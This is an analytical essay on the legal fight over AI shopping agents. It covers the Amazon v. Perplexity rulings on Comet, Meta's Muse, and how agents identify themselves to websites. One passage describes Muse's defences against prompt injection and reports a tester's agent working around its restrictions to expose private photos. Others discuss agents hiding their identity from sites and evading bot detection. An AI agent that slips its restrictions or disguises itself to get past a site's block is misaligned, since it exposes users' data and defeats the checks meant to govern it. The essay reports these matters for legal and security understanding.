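3. The assistant sends Perplexity's servers an encrypted screenshot of the page, or a snapshot of its HTML code.
4. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, for example to type "bicycle pump" into the search box.
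5. The assistant types the words, the browser sends the search to Amazon, and Amazon returns a page of results.
6. The assistant sends Perplexity a picture of the results, and the servers reply with another instruction, perhaps to open the third pump on the list. This continues until the pump is in the basket.
7. The customer approves the purchase by hand.

The last step comes from Perplexity's description of its own product. Perplexity also claims there that the assistant cannot log in to Amazon by itself, so a customer who had not logged in would have to do so in the usual way.

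Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon in this loop, as Amazon's expert conceded, according to PPC Land. But the servers choose most of the clicks. Without them, the assistant would have a picture of a page and no instruction about what to do with it, and Smith accepts that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently".

Perplexity told the court that it uses the screenshots only to finish the task and, when necessary, to find software errors, and that it deletes them automatically within 30 days. It also said that the assistant never sends the company more than the user can see in the browser window. That claim is probably too broad, because McSherry and colleagues, who supported Perplexity, wrote that the assistant may also send "any potentially relevant browsing history". Smith quoted their description without noting the difference.

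### The briefs

In a 96-page brief filed on 1 April, Perplexity argued that it does not visit Amazon when a person uses Comet to do so, any more than Apple does when a person uses Safari. Safari can fill in a shopper's address and card details at the checkout, and nobody considers that a visit by Apple.

Perplexity also disputed every other element of the CFAA claim. On authorization, it compared the assistant viewing an account to someone looking over the user's shoulder. It said that Power Ventures had taken other people's private information, whereas Comet handles only that of the user who switched it on. On fairness, it pointed to Amazon's Buy For Me, which it said had listed Perplexity's own merchandise without permission. It also challenged Chesney's order by quoting her remark at the March hearing that she was "kind of stuck" with a statute broad enough to cover people who may be doing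 something beneficial.

Amazon replied on 22 April, according to Konnath. In Smith's summary, Amazon argued that the assistant acts autonomously and that Perplexity is responsible for its actions because Perplexity's servers direct it. Perplexity had itself supported Amazon's argument by saying that the assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Amazon considered Safari passive because it displays the page that its user opens, whereas an agent clicks through a shop. It added that Power Ventures had also carried out small tasks at its users' request and had lost its case.

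The brief by McSherry and colleagues, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation filed with Mozilla and three other organisations, was the most useful to the judges, who relied on its account of how Comet works. McSherry and colleagues argued that only the user can have entered Amazon's computers, because only the browser contacts Amazon, and that this alone required the court to reverse. The court accepted this argument, so it did not need their other main argument, about Amazon's public pages.

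The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, wrote about journalists and researchers who use similar software. In the Citizen Browser Project, volunteers installed a browser that let researchers see what Facebook and YouTube showed the volunteers. New York University's Ad Observatory collected political advertisements through a browser extension, and Meta threatened it with legal action. The two organisations argued that such a service "does not act at all for purposes of the CFAA", because the user acts and the service is a tool. The court took a position close to theirs, although these research tools are easier to defend than software that shops, because they mostly record what a volunteer sees.

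### The hearing of 11 June

Smith heard the case in Seattle with Eric Tung, another Ninth Circuit judge, and John Hinderaker, a district judge from Arizona who was filling in. Brittain reports in *US appeals court tests limits of 1986 computer fraud law* that the judges asked whether the agent or its user had accessed Amazon, and whether Perplexity had the intent the CFAA requires.

In one possible view, Tung suggested, "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on the proper analogy. His own analogy was unfavorable to Perplexity. If a tenant lends a key to someone the landlord has banned from the building, the borrower is the one who enters, and under Power Ventures the tenant's permission would not excuse him.

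Hinderaker found the case hard because the 1986 law was "not really built" for AI, and he asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (Riley, 2026) reports that one judge also worried about the unintended consequences of upholding Chesney's order.

### Why the user is the one who accesses Amazon

The opinion of 4 August drops the key. In Smith's version the user goes into Amazon personally and carries a tool.

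He first traced the route of the data, quoting McSherry and colleagues at length, and concluded that Perplexity does not communicate directly with Amazon's servers. That conclusion alone was not enough for Perplexity to win, because a company might still enter a computer through software that it controls.

Smith concluded that the assistant itself could not violate the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization. He read "whoever" to mean a person, and the statutory definition he cited includes companies as well as individuals but does not mention software. The assistant, he wrote, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it may be. The court therefore did not have to answer Hinderaker's question about intent.

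Perplexity is a company, though, and could be a "whoever", so Smith asked whether it uses the assistant to access Amazon. He took the meaning of access from *Van Buren*, where the Supreme Court described it as entering a computer system or part of one, such as a folder or database. He concluded that "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers", with the assistant's help. Perplexity may receive screenshots and send instructions, but those activities "by themselves" do not amount to entry.

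The ruling depends on this last step, but Smith gives it only a few sentences. The route of the data can't be enough to justify it. If a thief infected a woman's computer and steered it through her bank account, every request would leave from her machine with her cookie, and the thief's server would never contact the bank, yet nobody would say that she was the one who accessed the account. Comet differs from the thief because the user asked it to shop. The words "by themselves" leave room for that distinction, but Smith does not say how much a user has to ask for, and Amazon focused on this omission when it sought a rehearing.

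### Power Ventures and BrandTotal

Chesney had followed Power Ventures. Smith did not, reasoning that the judges in 2016 had "assumed without discussion" that Power accessed Facebook and had focused on authorization. Courts generally do not treat an earlier case as settling a point that nobody examined in it. But Smith conceded that the 2016 opinion implied that Power had accessed Facebook's servers.

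Smith writes that the two cases differ "in several respects" but describes only this one, which is more a difference between the opinions than between the companies. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) gives a better reason for distinguishing the cases. In its reading, Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine, whereas Comet's requests to Amazon come from the user's computer. The judges probably had this difference in mind, and stating it would have given the ruling a sounder basis.

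Perplexity's preferred precedent was *Meta Platforms v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 decision by a federal district court in California. BrandTotal's browser extension, UpVoice 2021, logged the data that Facebook sent to people as they used the site normally, and sent it to BrandTotal. The district court held that this was not access to Meta's computers, because the extension read only what had already reached the user and did not itself communicate with Meta's servers.

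Comet's assistant resembles the extension when it takes a screenshot, but not when it then clicks on something and causes the browser to send Amazon a new request. Smith acknowledged that the assistant "appears to do more than passive data collection", so he did not rest the decision on BrandTotal either. He noted that he had no close precedent.

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the result as an important step in distinguishing Power Ventures, though it did not revoke that decision outright, as some had hoped. The older rule about authorization still stands. Smith expressly left the other elements of the claim undecided, including whether staff time counts as a loss. If a court finds that an agent company does access a site, the company will still have to explain why it continued after the site's owner told it to stop.

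### The risk to users

Smith supported his reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule also applies to civil claims under the CFAA. He wrote that even if Amazon's interpretation was reasonable, it was novel and far removed from the law's purpose of preventing hacking.

Smith also reasoned that under Amazon's theory, Perplexity commits an offence whenever Comet enters an account, so the customer who told Comet to do so may have conspired in that offence or aided it. He thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping this way.

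Smith's theory does not obviously make users safer. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added his comments to McCarthy's article, asks where users stand if Perplexity is not liable, and whether Amazon could now bring anti-hacking claims against them. Smith's theory treats the customer as the person who accesses the computer, whereas Amazon's treated her as at most an accomplice. *Van Buren* probably protects her under the CFAA as long as her login works. That protection would be weaker if Amazon closed her account and she found another way in.

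### California's statute

The court's two-paragraph discussion of the CDAFA is perhaps the least convincing part of the opinion. Amazon had argued that California's law defines access more broadly than the federal one, and Smith accepted that Amazon might be right. He held that the claim failed anyway because the statute still concerns the person who accesses a computer or causes the access, and that person is the user.

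But the CDAFA forbids causing a computer "to be accessed" as well as accessing it directly. In the bicycle pump example, the customer causes the visit to Amazon by asking for it, but Perplexity's servers arguably cause each request by telling the assistant where to click. An event can have two causes, and Smith does not explain why only the customer's request counts. Even McSherry and colleagues noted in a footnote that the CDAFA's broader definition of access governs Amazon's claim under that statute, though they did not say how Perplexity's instructions fit that definition.

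### Harm and the public interest

Perplexity had complained that Chesney let her view of the merits decide the other requirements for an injunction. Smith rejected the strongest form of this complaint because she had discussed each requirement, but he disagreed with her on all of them.

Smith allowed that a company likely to win a CFAA claim might not need much further proof of harm. Without a finding that it was likely to win, Amazon had to show that Comet threatened it with real damage, and he thought its evidence was weak. Amazon had repeated its complaint that Comet might miss the best price. Smith contrasted this with an earlier case in which customs officers had held up goods that an importer had already promised to new customers, who would not get what they had ordered. A Comet user who overpays for a pump has chosen to let software do the shopping, and it is uncertain how much she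 would blame Amazon.

The security evidence was little stronger. Only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. Perplexity said the expert could not fully reproduce the attacks and that Perplexity had since fixed the weaknesses. These are fair criticisms of the evidence in this case, but they do not show that an agent inside a customer's account is safe. Smith accepted that Amazon's evidence gave some support to the idea that Comet might introduce risks.

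The balance of hardship then favoured Perplexity, because an injunction would have stopped it from fully operating a product on which it had spent heavily. On the public interest, Smith wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". McCarthy calls Chesney's conclusions on these points "thin and largely circular", but Smith's are not much better supported. Chesney had reasoned that the public benefits from stopping conduct that probably breaks the law, and Smith reasoned that it does not benefit from stopping conduct that is probably lawful.

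### What the court left open

Smith stressed the limits of the decision, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The holding covers only the meaning of access in the two anti-hacking statutes, as applied to Comet's assistant on Amazon, on the evidence then before the court. The court was also only predicting who will win. The answer could change if Amazon later proves that Perplexity controls the assistant in a way that gives Perplexity itself access.

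The court also did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the part of the law that deals with wrongs outside contract. Wilson Sonsini mentions trespass to chattels, which would mean interfering with Amazon's property, in this case its servers, and tortious interference, which would mean disrupting Amazon's contracts or business relationships. The firm also lists the anti-circumvention rule that Reddit has used against Perplexity.

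A footnote preserves Amazon's power to regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". The words "for its users" matter because, according to PPC Land, Amazon has acknowledged that its Conditions of Use bind its customers and that Perplexity is not a party to them. Amazon can therefore forbid its customers to use an agent on its site, and presumably close the accounts of those who do. But it would not want to punish people for buying from it, and it would first have to work out which of them are using Comet. A tortious interference claim looks more attractive to Amazon, because it would target Perplexity for encouraging customers to break the terms.

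Immediately after the ruling, Wilson Sonsini advised makers of agents to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their tools visit, and Cooley warned that agents which do not relay their requests through the user's computer carry more risk. This advice is sensible, but websites find agents on the user's own device the hardest to recognise. The ruling therefore gives companies a legal reason to choose that design without giving them any reason to make their agents identify themselves.

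That omission is striking because Smith describes Perplexity's decision not to identify the assistant as the core of the dispute. He notes that the parties still disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the assistant's user-agent string after Amazon's first successful block. Neither point affected the outcome, because once the user is the one who accesses Amazon, whether the agent is identified makes no difference to the CFAA claim against Perplexity.

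### Older cases about who pressed the button

Goldman points out that courts have long struggled to decide who performs an act when a customer uses a company's machine, and he compares the ruling with two earlier cases.

The first is *Cablevision*, a copyright case about a video recorder that Cablevision ran as a service. Customers chose programmes to record, and the company's system stored the copies. The court held that the customers had made the copies because they had pressed the button. Perplexity's position looks stronger than Cablevision's in one respect, because the Comet browser runs on the customer's own computer. It looks weaker in another, because a customer who presses "record" determines what the machine will do, while a customer who asks for a cheap bicycle pump leaves Perplexity's models to search, compare and choose the product.

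In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), by contrast, Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman calls the facts murky, but as he understands them, RMG gave ticket brokers software that grabbed scarce tickets, and the brokers operated it. RMG continued to help them, for example by relaying their purchase requests through many IP addresses associated with RMG so that Ticketmaster would block fewer requests.

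| Case | What the customer did | What the company did | Who answered for the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cablevision* | Chose a programme and pressed "record" | Stored the copy on its own system | The customer |
| *Ticketmaster v. RMG* | Operated the ticket-buying software | Supplied the software and relayed requests | RMG |
| *BrandTotal* | Used Facebook normally | Logged what Facebook had sent the user | Not BrandTotal, under the CFAA |
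| Power Ventures | Agreed to share a promotion | Caused the messages to go out | Power |
| Amazon v. Perplexity | Gave the assistant a task | Chose the steps from its own servers | Probably the user |

Goldman asks whether Smith's reasoning would have left Ticketmaster with claims only against the brokers, or whether the RMG case shows that Amazon should beat Perplexity on some other legal theory. The two results could be reconciled on the ground that RMG relayed the brokers' requests to Ticketmaster through its own network, while no Perplexity machine stands between the customer and Amazon. That distinction would be clear, but it would do little to identify who made the decisions.

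The opinion doesn't firmly draw the line there. Smith leaves room for a case in which Perplexity "may exercise control over the Assistant", which invites later courts to examine everything a provider does for its users. Goldman expects that at some undefined point the law will treat the provider as the one acting. He thinks this could make the cases consistent, but with unpredictable results and expensive lawsuits.

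He doesn't think Amazon's position is unreasonable, either. The company had clearly said it did not want these agents, and site operators need the power to refuse visitors to fend off attacks. But operators also tend to claim more of that power than they should have, and people cannot be expected to check whether they have permission to use every site they open.

### Amazon's petition for a rehearing

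On 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case before 11 judges. Its best argument, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, concerned users who tell Comet to "order paper towels" without naming a shop. Perplexity's "reasoning layer" then picks Amazon, has the assistant present the user's stored credentials and clicks through the protected pages. Amazon wrote that in this sequence "the user never chose to visit the Amazon store" and Perplexity made all the decisions.

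The opinion's description of Comet starts with a user who directs the assistant to Amazon. A request that names neither the shop nor the product is therefore difficult for the opinion, because the user has done much less of what Smith credits to her. If she had sent a human helper with the same request, the helper would have entered the shop, and it would sound odd to say that she had gone there herself with assistance.

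Still, Amazon exaggerated when it said that Perplexity made all the decisions. The customer in this story logged in to her Amazon account in Comet and switched the assistant on. According to Perplexity, she must also approve the order before it goes through. The "stored credentials" are presumably her login cookie, which is consistent with Perplexity's statement that the assistant cannot log in by itself.

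MLex (2026) reports that Amazon also complained that the panel had failed to defer to Chesney's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, presumably Power Ventures. An appeals court reviewing an injunction is supposed to accept a trial judge's factual findings unless they are illogical, implausible or unsupported by the record. But the parties agreed about the path of the data, and whether that path amounts to "access" is a question about what a statute means, on which the panel owed Chesney no deference. Amazon had a better case on control, which is partly a question of fact. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, made that point in support of the petition and warned of "profound uncertainty" about when a company is responsible for what its agent does (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*,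 2026).

Amazon also feared that the decision would "occupy the field", according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (2026), because there is so little other case law about agents. That seems likely despite what Smith wrote about narrow facts, because judges with a new kind of case tend to rely on the nearest appellate opinion, and this will be the nearest one for some time.

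The Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request to rehear the case on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The refusal left the ruling in force without endorsing its reasoning. Amazon went back to the district court with an amended complaint. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that Amazon's claims over Comet on iPhones and iPads could proceed.

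## Agents that run on the company's servers: Comet on iPhones and Meta's Muse

Perplexity won its appeal in August largely because desktop Comet connects to Amazon from the customer's own computer. Other agents run the browser on the company's machines, and the court did not say who accesses a website in that case. Amazon has raised the question twice since September 2026. It amended its lawsuit, which now includes claims about Comet on iPhones and iPads, and it blocked Muse, a personal agent that Meta runs in its own cloud.

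### A purchase made from a data centre

Suppose the customer who wanted a bicycle pump asks for it on her phone, using an agent that runs on its maker's servers. Her phone sends the request to the company. A browser on one of the company's machines requests a page from Amazon, and Amazon sends the page there. The company's AI model reads the page and picks the next click, which the browser carries out. When the pump is in the basket, the company messages her to approve the order. Her phone never contacts Amazon, whereas Comet on a desktop computer contacts Amazon from her own machine rather than from Perplexity's servers.

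Her login has to move too, because the browser in the data centre must hold the cookie that identifies her to Amazon. To get it there, she usually has to type her password into the remote browser or let the company store the password.

The company in this example contacts Amazon from its own computer. If the August ruling depends on the route the data takes, the company's position would resemble that of Power Ventures, which lost to Facebook in 2016, and Amazon's refusal to allow access would probably override the customer's permission.

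But the route of the data can't by itself determine who accessed a website. Many office workers use a desktop that runs in a cloud provider's data centre. When one of them opens Amazon, the request comes from the provider's machine, but nobody thinks the provider is the one visiting the site. The same is true of a VPN, which relays its customers' traffic through its own servers. Judge Smith called Comet's assistant a tool, and running it on a rented computer doesn't obviously change that. In *Cablevision*, the court held that the customers had made the copies, even though the copies were on the company's equipment.

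An office worker using a rented desktop decides what to click, whereas an agent company's model determines the clicks for a shopper. Perplexity's servers also determine the clicks for desktop Comet, and Smith held that this alone did not make Perplexity the one who enters Amazon. His opinion does not address a company that also runs the browser, and so both determines each step and makes the connection.

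### Amazon's amended complaint

Amazon filed its amended complaint on 21 September, 11 days after the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the appeal. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court with a statement that was inconsistent with the facts about Perplexity's own servers.

Amazon presumably meant the claim that Perplexity's appeal depended on. In March, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), Perplexity had said that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users of the Comet browser". If some of the requests to Amazon came from Perplexity's machines, the claim was wrong about at least those requests.

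In its claims about iPhones and iPads, Amazon is probably alleging that Comet hands shopping tasks to a browser on Perplexity's servers, which then connects to Amazon. Perplexity built desktop Comet on Chromium and could not simply copy it to the iPhone, because Apple has long required iPhone browsers, outside a few jurisdictions, to use its own engine, WebKit. The iPhone's operating system also suspends most apps soon after the user leaves them, which can interrupt an agent in the middle of a task. Running the browser on a server avoids both problems.

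If that is how it works, Perplexity's earlier assurance that users' credentials never reach its servers, reported by Insurance Journal, also needs qualifying. A remote browser would need at least a customer's login cookie to shop in her account. The assurance could still be true of passwords and of the desktop version, but an iPhone user would learn much less from it about who can get into her account.

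It is harder to say whether Perplexity misled the judges. Amazon's own expert had conceded that Perplexity's servers did not contact Amazon, presumably about the desktop browser. Perplexity's statement could have been accurate about that browser and still misleading if the judges took it to cover every version of Comet. Because the Ninth Circuit limited its ruling to the evidence it had, Amazon does not need to prove bad faith to get a different result. It only needs to show that the phone version works differently. The accusation of dishonesty may still help Amazon, since the judge will have to decide how far to trust Perplexity's descriptions of its own software.

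Constantin writes that the amended complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon had good reason to change course, because the August ruling went against it on both anti-hacking statutes but did not affect its terms of service. Since Perplexity is not a party to those terms, Amazon could argue that the company encouraged customers to break them, or look for people at Perplexity who had accepted them.

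### The claim about Perplexity's employees

Perplexity's staff may include such people. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim about Perplexity employees "doing the tinkering" might be viable, according to Eslinger (2026). The tinkering was presumably work on Comet that involved using it on Amazon. To test whether the August 2025 update got past Amazon's barrier, for example, an engineer would have had to log in to an Amazon account and let the agent try.

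The August ruling helps Amazon with a claim like this. If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, and the user is a Perplexity engineer doing his job, Perplexity can hardly reply that someone else accessed the site, because companies act through their employees. Amazon had already told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store. The engineer would also have accepted the Conditions of Use when he opened his Amazon account, unless he was using someone else's. The argument doesn't depend on where the browser runs, so it would work for desktop Comet too.

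The claim's weakness is its narrow scope. A few engineers' test sessions would not justify an order against everything customers do with Comet, and the damages might be small. But an order that stopped Perplexity's staff from testing the agent on Amazon would make it hard for the company to keep Comet working there each time Amazon changed its pages.

### The ruling reported on 1 December

At the November hearing, Perplexity asked the judge to dismiss the amended lawsuit. Its best-known argument, that none of its computers contacts Amazon, does not help if Amazon is right about the iPhone version. Another argument from its appeal holds up much better when the assistant runs on a server. According to Wilson Sonsini, Perplexity had said that any intent to enter protected areas such as the checkout page is the user's, because the assistant acts at the user's direction. The CFAA requires intent,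 and a customer's instruction is the same whether a laptop or a data centre carries it out. The hiQ rule on public pages would help Perplexity less, because a server has to be logged in to place an order.

On 1 December Eslinger (2026) reported that the judge had dismissed some of the lawsuit but allowed the claims about iPhones and iPads to proceed. The most vulnerable claims were any that treated Perplexity as the one accessing Amazon when a customer runs Comet on her own computer, a theory that the Ninth Circuit had found unlikely to succeed. The judge seems not to have read the August ruling as protecting every agent that acts on a user's request, since the iPhone claims survived. This evidence is weaker if the surviving claims are about contract, which the ruling barely addressed.

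In this decision, as in the Reddit case, the judge had to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations were true. Amazon still has to prove them, including the allegation that Perplexity's servers connect to Amazon.

This should be easier to check than most of what the two companies disagree about. Amazon's logs record each request's IP address, and Perplexity's records should show what its machines sent. But Perplexity has said that it rents browsers from BrowserBase for some tasks, and if it did the same for iPhone users, the court would have to decide whether a rented browser counts as Perplexity's computer.

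### How Muse works

Meta openly advertises that Muse's browser runs on the company's servers. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), published at the launch on 8 September, describes an agent that people message as they would a friend, in its own app or in WhatsApp. Muse can open a browser, fill in forms, negotiate a bill and buy things. Each user gets a virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in software on Meta's servers, where the agent runs and the user's data is stored. Its browser is a version of Chromium, according to AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant*. Muse does not need the user's phone to be on, so it can continue a task for weeks, such as watching for an item that sells out quickly.

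Meta put much of its effort into limiting what a deceived agent could do. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that the company designed the system assuming the agent may be under attack from the material it reads. The agent therefore runs in a sealed-off part of the virtual machine and does not see the user's real credentials. According to AI Central, the model works with placeholder passwords, and a separate process substitutes the real ones only as the data leaves for the network. Hidden instructions on a web page could not make the model reveal a stored password, because the model never had it. When Muse pays through Link, Stripe's payment service, it uses a single-use card number.

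These measures do not stop a hijacked agent from misusing an account it has already entered. To prevent this, Meta relies on Sentinel, a second agent on the same virtual machine that must approve everything Muse sends to the internet. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) also describes this arrangement in Meta's cloud. Sentinel asks the user when it needs permission, and Muse checks with them before buying something or sending an email.

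Sheasha admits that Muse "can and will still make mistakes". Meta offers researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user, which suggests that it takes the threat seriously but not that it has solved the problem. Early testing was mixed. AI Central cites a Reuters report in which one employee praised Muse for managing travel for a three-week honeymoon, while another tester's agent worked around its restrictions and exposed personal iCloud photos.

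### Amazon's block

Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse altogether, and Meta declined. Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of Sunday 20 September, Bishop (2026) reported that night in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. People who sent Muse to the store saw a message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" and that Amazon's customers had agreed to those conditions.

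Amazon addressed the warning to its customers, who are bound by its conditions, using the power that the August ruling had expressly left it. Customers who have read the warning cannot easily claim that they did not know the rule. Meta cannot easily claim this either, which would help Amazon if it ever accused Meta of encouraging people to break their contracts.

Amazon blocked Muse 12 days after its launch. It took almost six weeks to introduce a barrier against Comet, which kept the agent out for less than a day. Part of the reason for the difference is probably that traffic from Meta's data centres is much easier to identify than traffic from customers' homes.

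By late September Amazon was in direct talks with Meta and would not comment on possible legal action, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. Constantin points out that the two companies are business partners, so both have reasons to reach an agreement. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon also planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

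### Amazon's objections and Meta's description

Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while it browses, and that Meta never told Amazon it would be using the store. Meta's launch announcement does not mention how Muse presents itself to websites, and Constantin reports that Meta did not respond to questions from Bloomberg, Business Insider or GeekWire. Sheasha describes connectors for email and other systems, which Meta built with each provider's help using the provider's software interface. Muse can use its browser for shops that have not agreed to work with Meta.

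Amazon and Meta describe Muse's handling of credentials differently, but both accounts can be true. Amazon says that Muse appears to capture and store them, which Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* contrasts with Meta's statement that Muse has "no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". Meta says in the same announcement that credentials, including passwords that people type into the browser themselves, go into secure storage on the virtual machine. Amazon is therefore right that a system in Meta's cloud keeps them. Meta says the AI model cannot read them, which matters for prompt injection but does not fully address a shop's concern about who else holds its customers' passwords.

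Meta could read more of users' data than its model can. AI Central notes that in the launch version of Muse, company policy restricts employees' access to this data, but encryption does not enforce the policy. Meta has promised a Confidential VM for later in 2026, which would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds. This would address Amazon's concern about storage better than anything in the present design, provided that the independent audits Meta has promised confirm that it works as described.

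Amazon also accuses Muse of scraping account data. Digital Trends reports that, by Amazon's own description, Muse can open account pages and order histories when the user instructs it to. "Scraping" is a loaded word for this because, as with Comet, an agent may need the order history to reorder something. A fairer question is what Meta does with the data afterwards. Meta says it does not share conversations or the data on the virtual machine with its advertising systems. Users can opt out of having their interactions train Meta's AI models, which implies that Meta may use them for training by default.

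Amazon's complaint about personalisation is less convincing. According to Constantin, Amazon told Business Insider that agents bypass the personalisation on its shopping pages and show people products without regard to their history. This does not fit well with the complaint about account data, because an agent that has read the order history could take it into account.

Amazon also repeated its argument from the Comet dispute that apps which buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect a refusal. Its spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared Muse to food delivery apps and to online travel agencies that sell airline tickets. The airline example may also count against Amazon, since the Electronic Frontier Foundation has argued that consumers lose when airlines undermine fare-comparison services.

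Amazon is poorly placed to complain that Meta launched Muse without asking first, because Amazon did the same to brands with Buy For Me. But Amazon says that Buy For Me identifies itself and lets brands opt out. By that standard, Meta's refusal to remove Amazon's store after Amazon objected is a more serious fault than launching without permission, as is any failure to disclose whose agent is visiting.

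### The three designs under the August ruling

The table compares how each agent reaches Amazon and how the August reasoning would apply to its maker. "Alleged" marks Amazon's unproved claims.

| Point | Comet on a desktop computer | Comet on an iPhone or iPad | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose machine sends the request to Amazon | The user's | Perplexity's, on the likeliest reading of Amazon's case (alleged) | Meta's, according to Meta |
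| Where the login is kept | On the user's device, according to Perplexity | At least partly on Perplexity's servers, if the row above is right (inferred) | In secure storage on the virtual machine, according to Meta |
| Whether the agent identifies itself | No, it uses Chrome's user-agent string | Not established | No (alleged) |
| How the August reasoning would apply | The user accesses Amazon, so Amazon will probably lose its anti-hacking claims | The ruling may not protect Perplexity, and Amazon's claims are proceeding | Meta could not argue that its computers never contact Amazon |

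If Amazon sued Meta under the CFAA, Meta would have to argue that Muse is the user's tool. Meta's description of the product would help. Sheasha writes that "you and your Muse share your own dedicated computer in the cloud", which makes it sound as if Meta rents out a computer and the user shops with it. The user can also type into the browser herself, as she could on any rented desktop.

Other features of Muse, however, make it harder to maintain that the user was the one who went to Amazon, especially as Muse decides more without her. Meta promotes it as an agent that makes suggestions unprompted and advances a user's goals on its own. A user who asked for a cheaper way to feed her family might never have mentioned a shop. Amazon made the same point about paper towels when it asked for a rehearing in the Comet case. The point would have more force against an agent that keeps working for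 weeks while its user does something else.

Sentinel creates a further problem for Meta. Smith left open the possibility that a company could control its assistant closely enough to count as the one who enters the site. Meta has said publicly that Sentinel, which it designed, must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet, and that Muse cannot override it. This is a sensible safety measure, but Amazon could cite it as evidence that Meta has the final say over each request, even though Sentinel passes some decisions to the user. A court that accepted this argument would be treating a company worse for supervising its agent. A ruling based only on which machine sends the request would avoid that result, but it would favour agents on users' own devices, where sites find them hardest to detect.

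## How agents can identify themselves, and what sites demand of them

A site that wants to treat agents differently from people can try to detect them or ask them to identify themselves. *FP-Agent* (2026) tested Cloudflare's bot detection on seven browser agents and found that it caught only one. The researchers' own system caught all seven by the way they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Technical details of the browser helped much less, because several agents share the same browser. The researchers' system may not work as well on future agents, whose makers could presumably vary their typing and scrolling. Cloudflare's result helps explain why sites put so much weight on agents identifying themselves.

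### Names and address lists

The simplest way for an agent to identify itself is to put its name in the user-agent string, but any other software can copy the name. *How to Detect Claude Duet*, by the bot-detection company Fingerprint, points this out about the personal agent that Anthropic launched in October 2026. An agent can add its name to Chrome's string, as Google's does, to stay compatible with sites that are strict about which browsers they accept.

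A published list of IP addresses is harder to abuse. A server sends its reply to the address on the request, so an impostor who forged one of Google's addresses would never receive the page. The list is less reliable when a company rents its machines, because the cloud provider owns the addresses. The agent company republishes some of them as its own, and a site has little way to check that the company actually uses them. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from its previous users.

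A local agent can't use an address list to identify itself. Comet's requests come from its users' homes, so Perplexity would have to publish every user's home IP address and correct the list whenever a broadband provider changed one. Even then, a shop could not tell the agent's clicks from those of the user or anyone else in the house.

*The Cyborg Session*, by CHEQ, another firm that sells detection, describes the industry as turning to local agents, partly because people hesitate to give their passwords to a remote machine and partly because a virtual machine for each user is expensive. But the large launches of autumn 2026, Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and Claude Duet, all run in the cloud, where companies could at least publish a list of the IP addresses their agents use.

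### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth identifies an agent by a cryptographic signature, which works from any IP address. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), by Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google, sets out the current draft. An agent's operator creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. It publishes the other key, which anyone can use to check signatures but not to make them.

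Suppose a shopping agent run from the domain agent.example wants to see a shop's bicycle pumps. Its request might look like this, with the long codes shortened and one line broken up:

```
GET /pumps HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
User-Agent: (the usual Chrome string)
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");created=1796119200;
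    expires=1796119260;keyid="Xk3...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:pQ7...:
```

The exchange has six steps:

1. In advance, the operator puts its public key in a file at a fixed path on its own domain, under `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`.
2. The agent lists the parts of the request that it will sign. Here they are the shop's domain ("@authority"), the method (GET, which asks for a page), the path and the Signature-Agent line. It adds the time, which is 10:00 UTC on 1 December 2026 in seconds since 1970, an expiry time one minute later, and an identifier computed from the public key.
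3. The agent signs all this with the private key and sends the request with the three extra lines.
4. The shop reads the Signature-Agent line and fetches the key file from agent.example, unless it already has a recent copy. It picks the key whose identifier matches.
5. The shop reassembles the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. The check fails if someone has changed the path or if the minute has passed.
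6. The shop applies whatever rule it has for agent.example.

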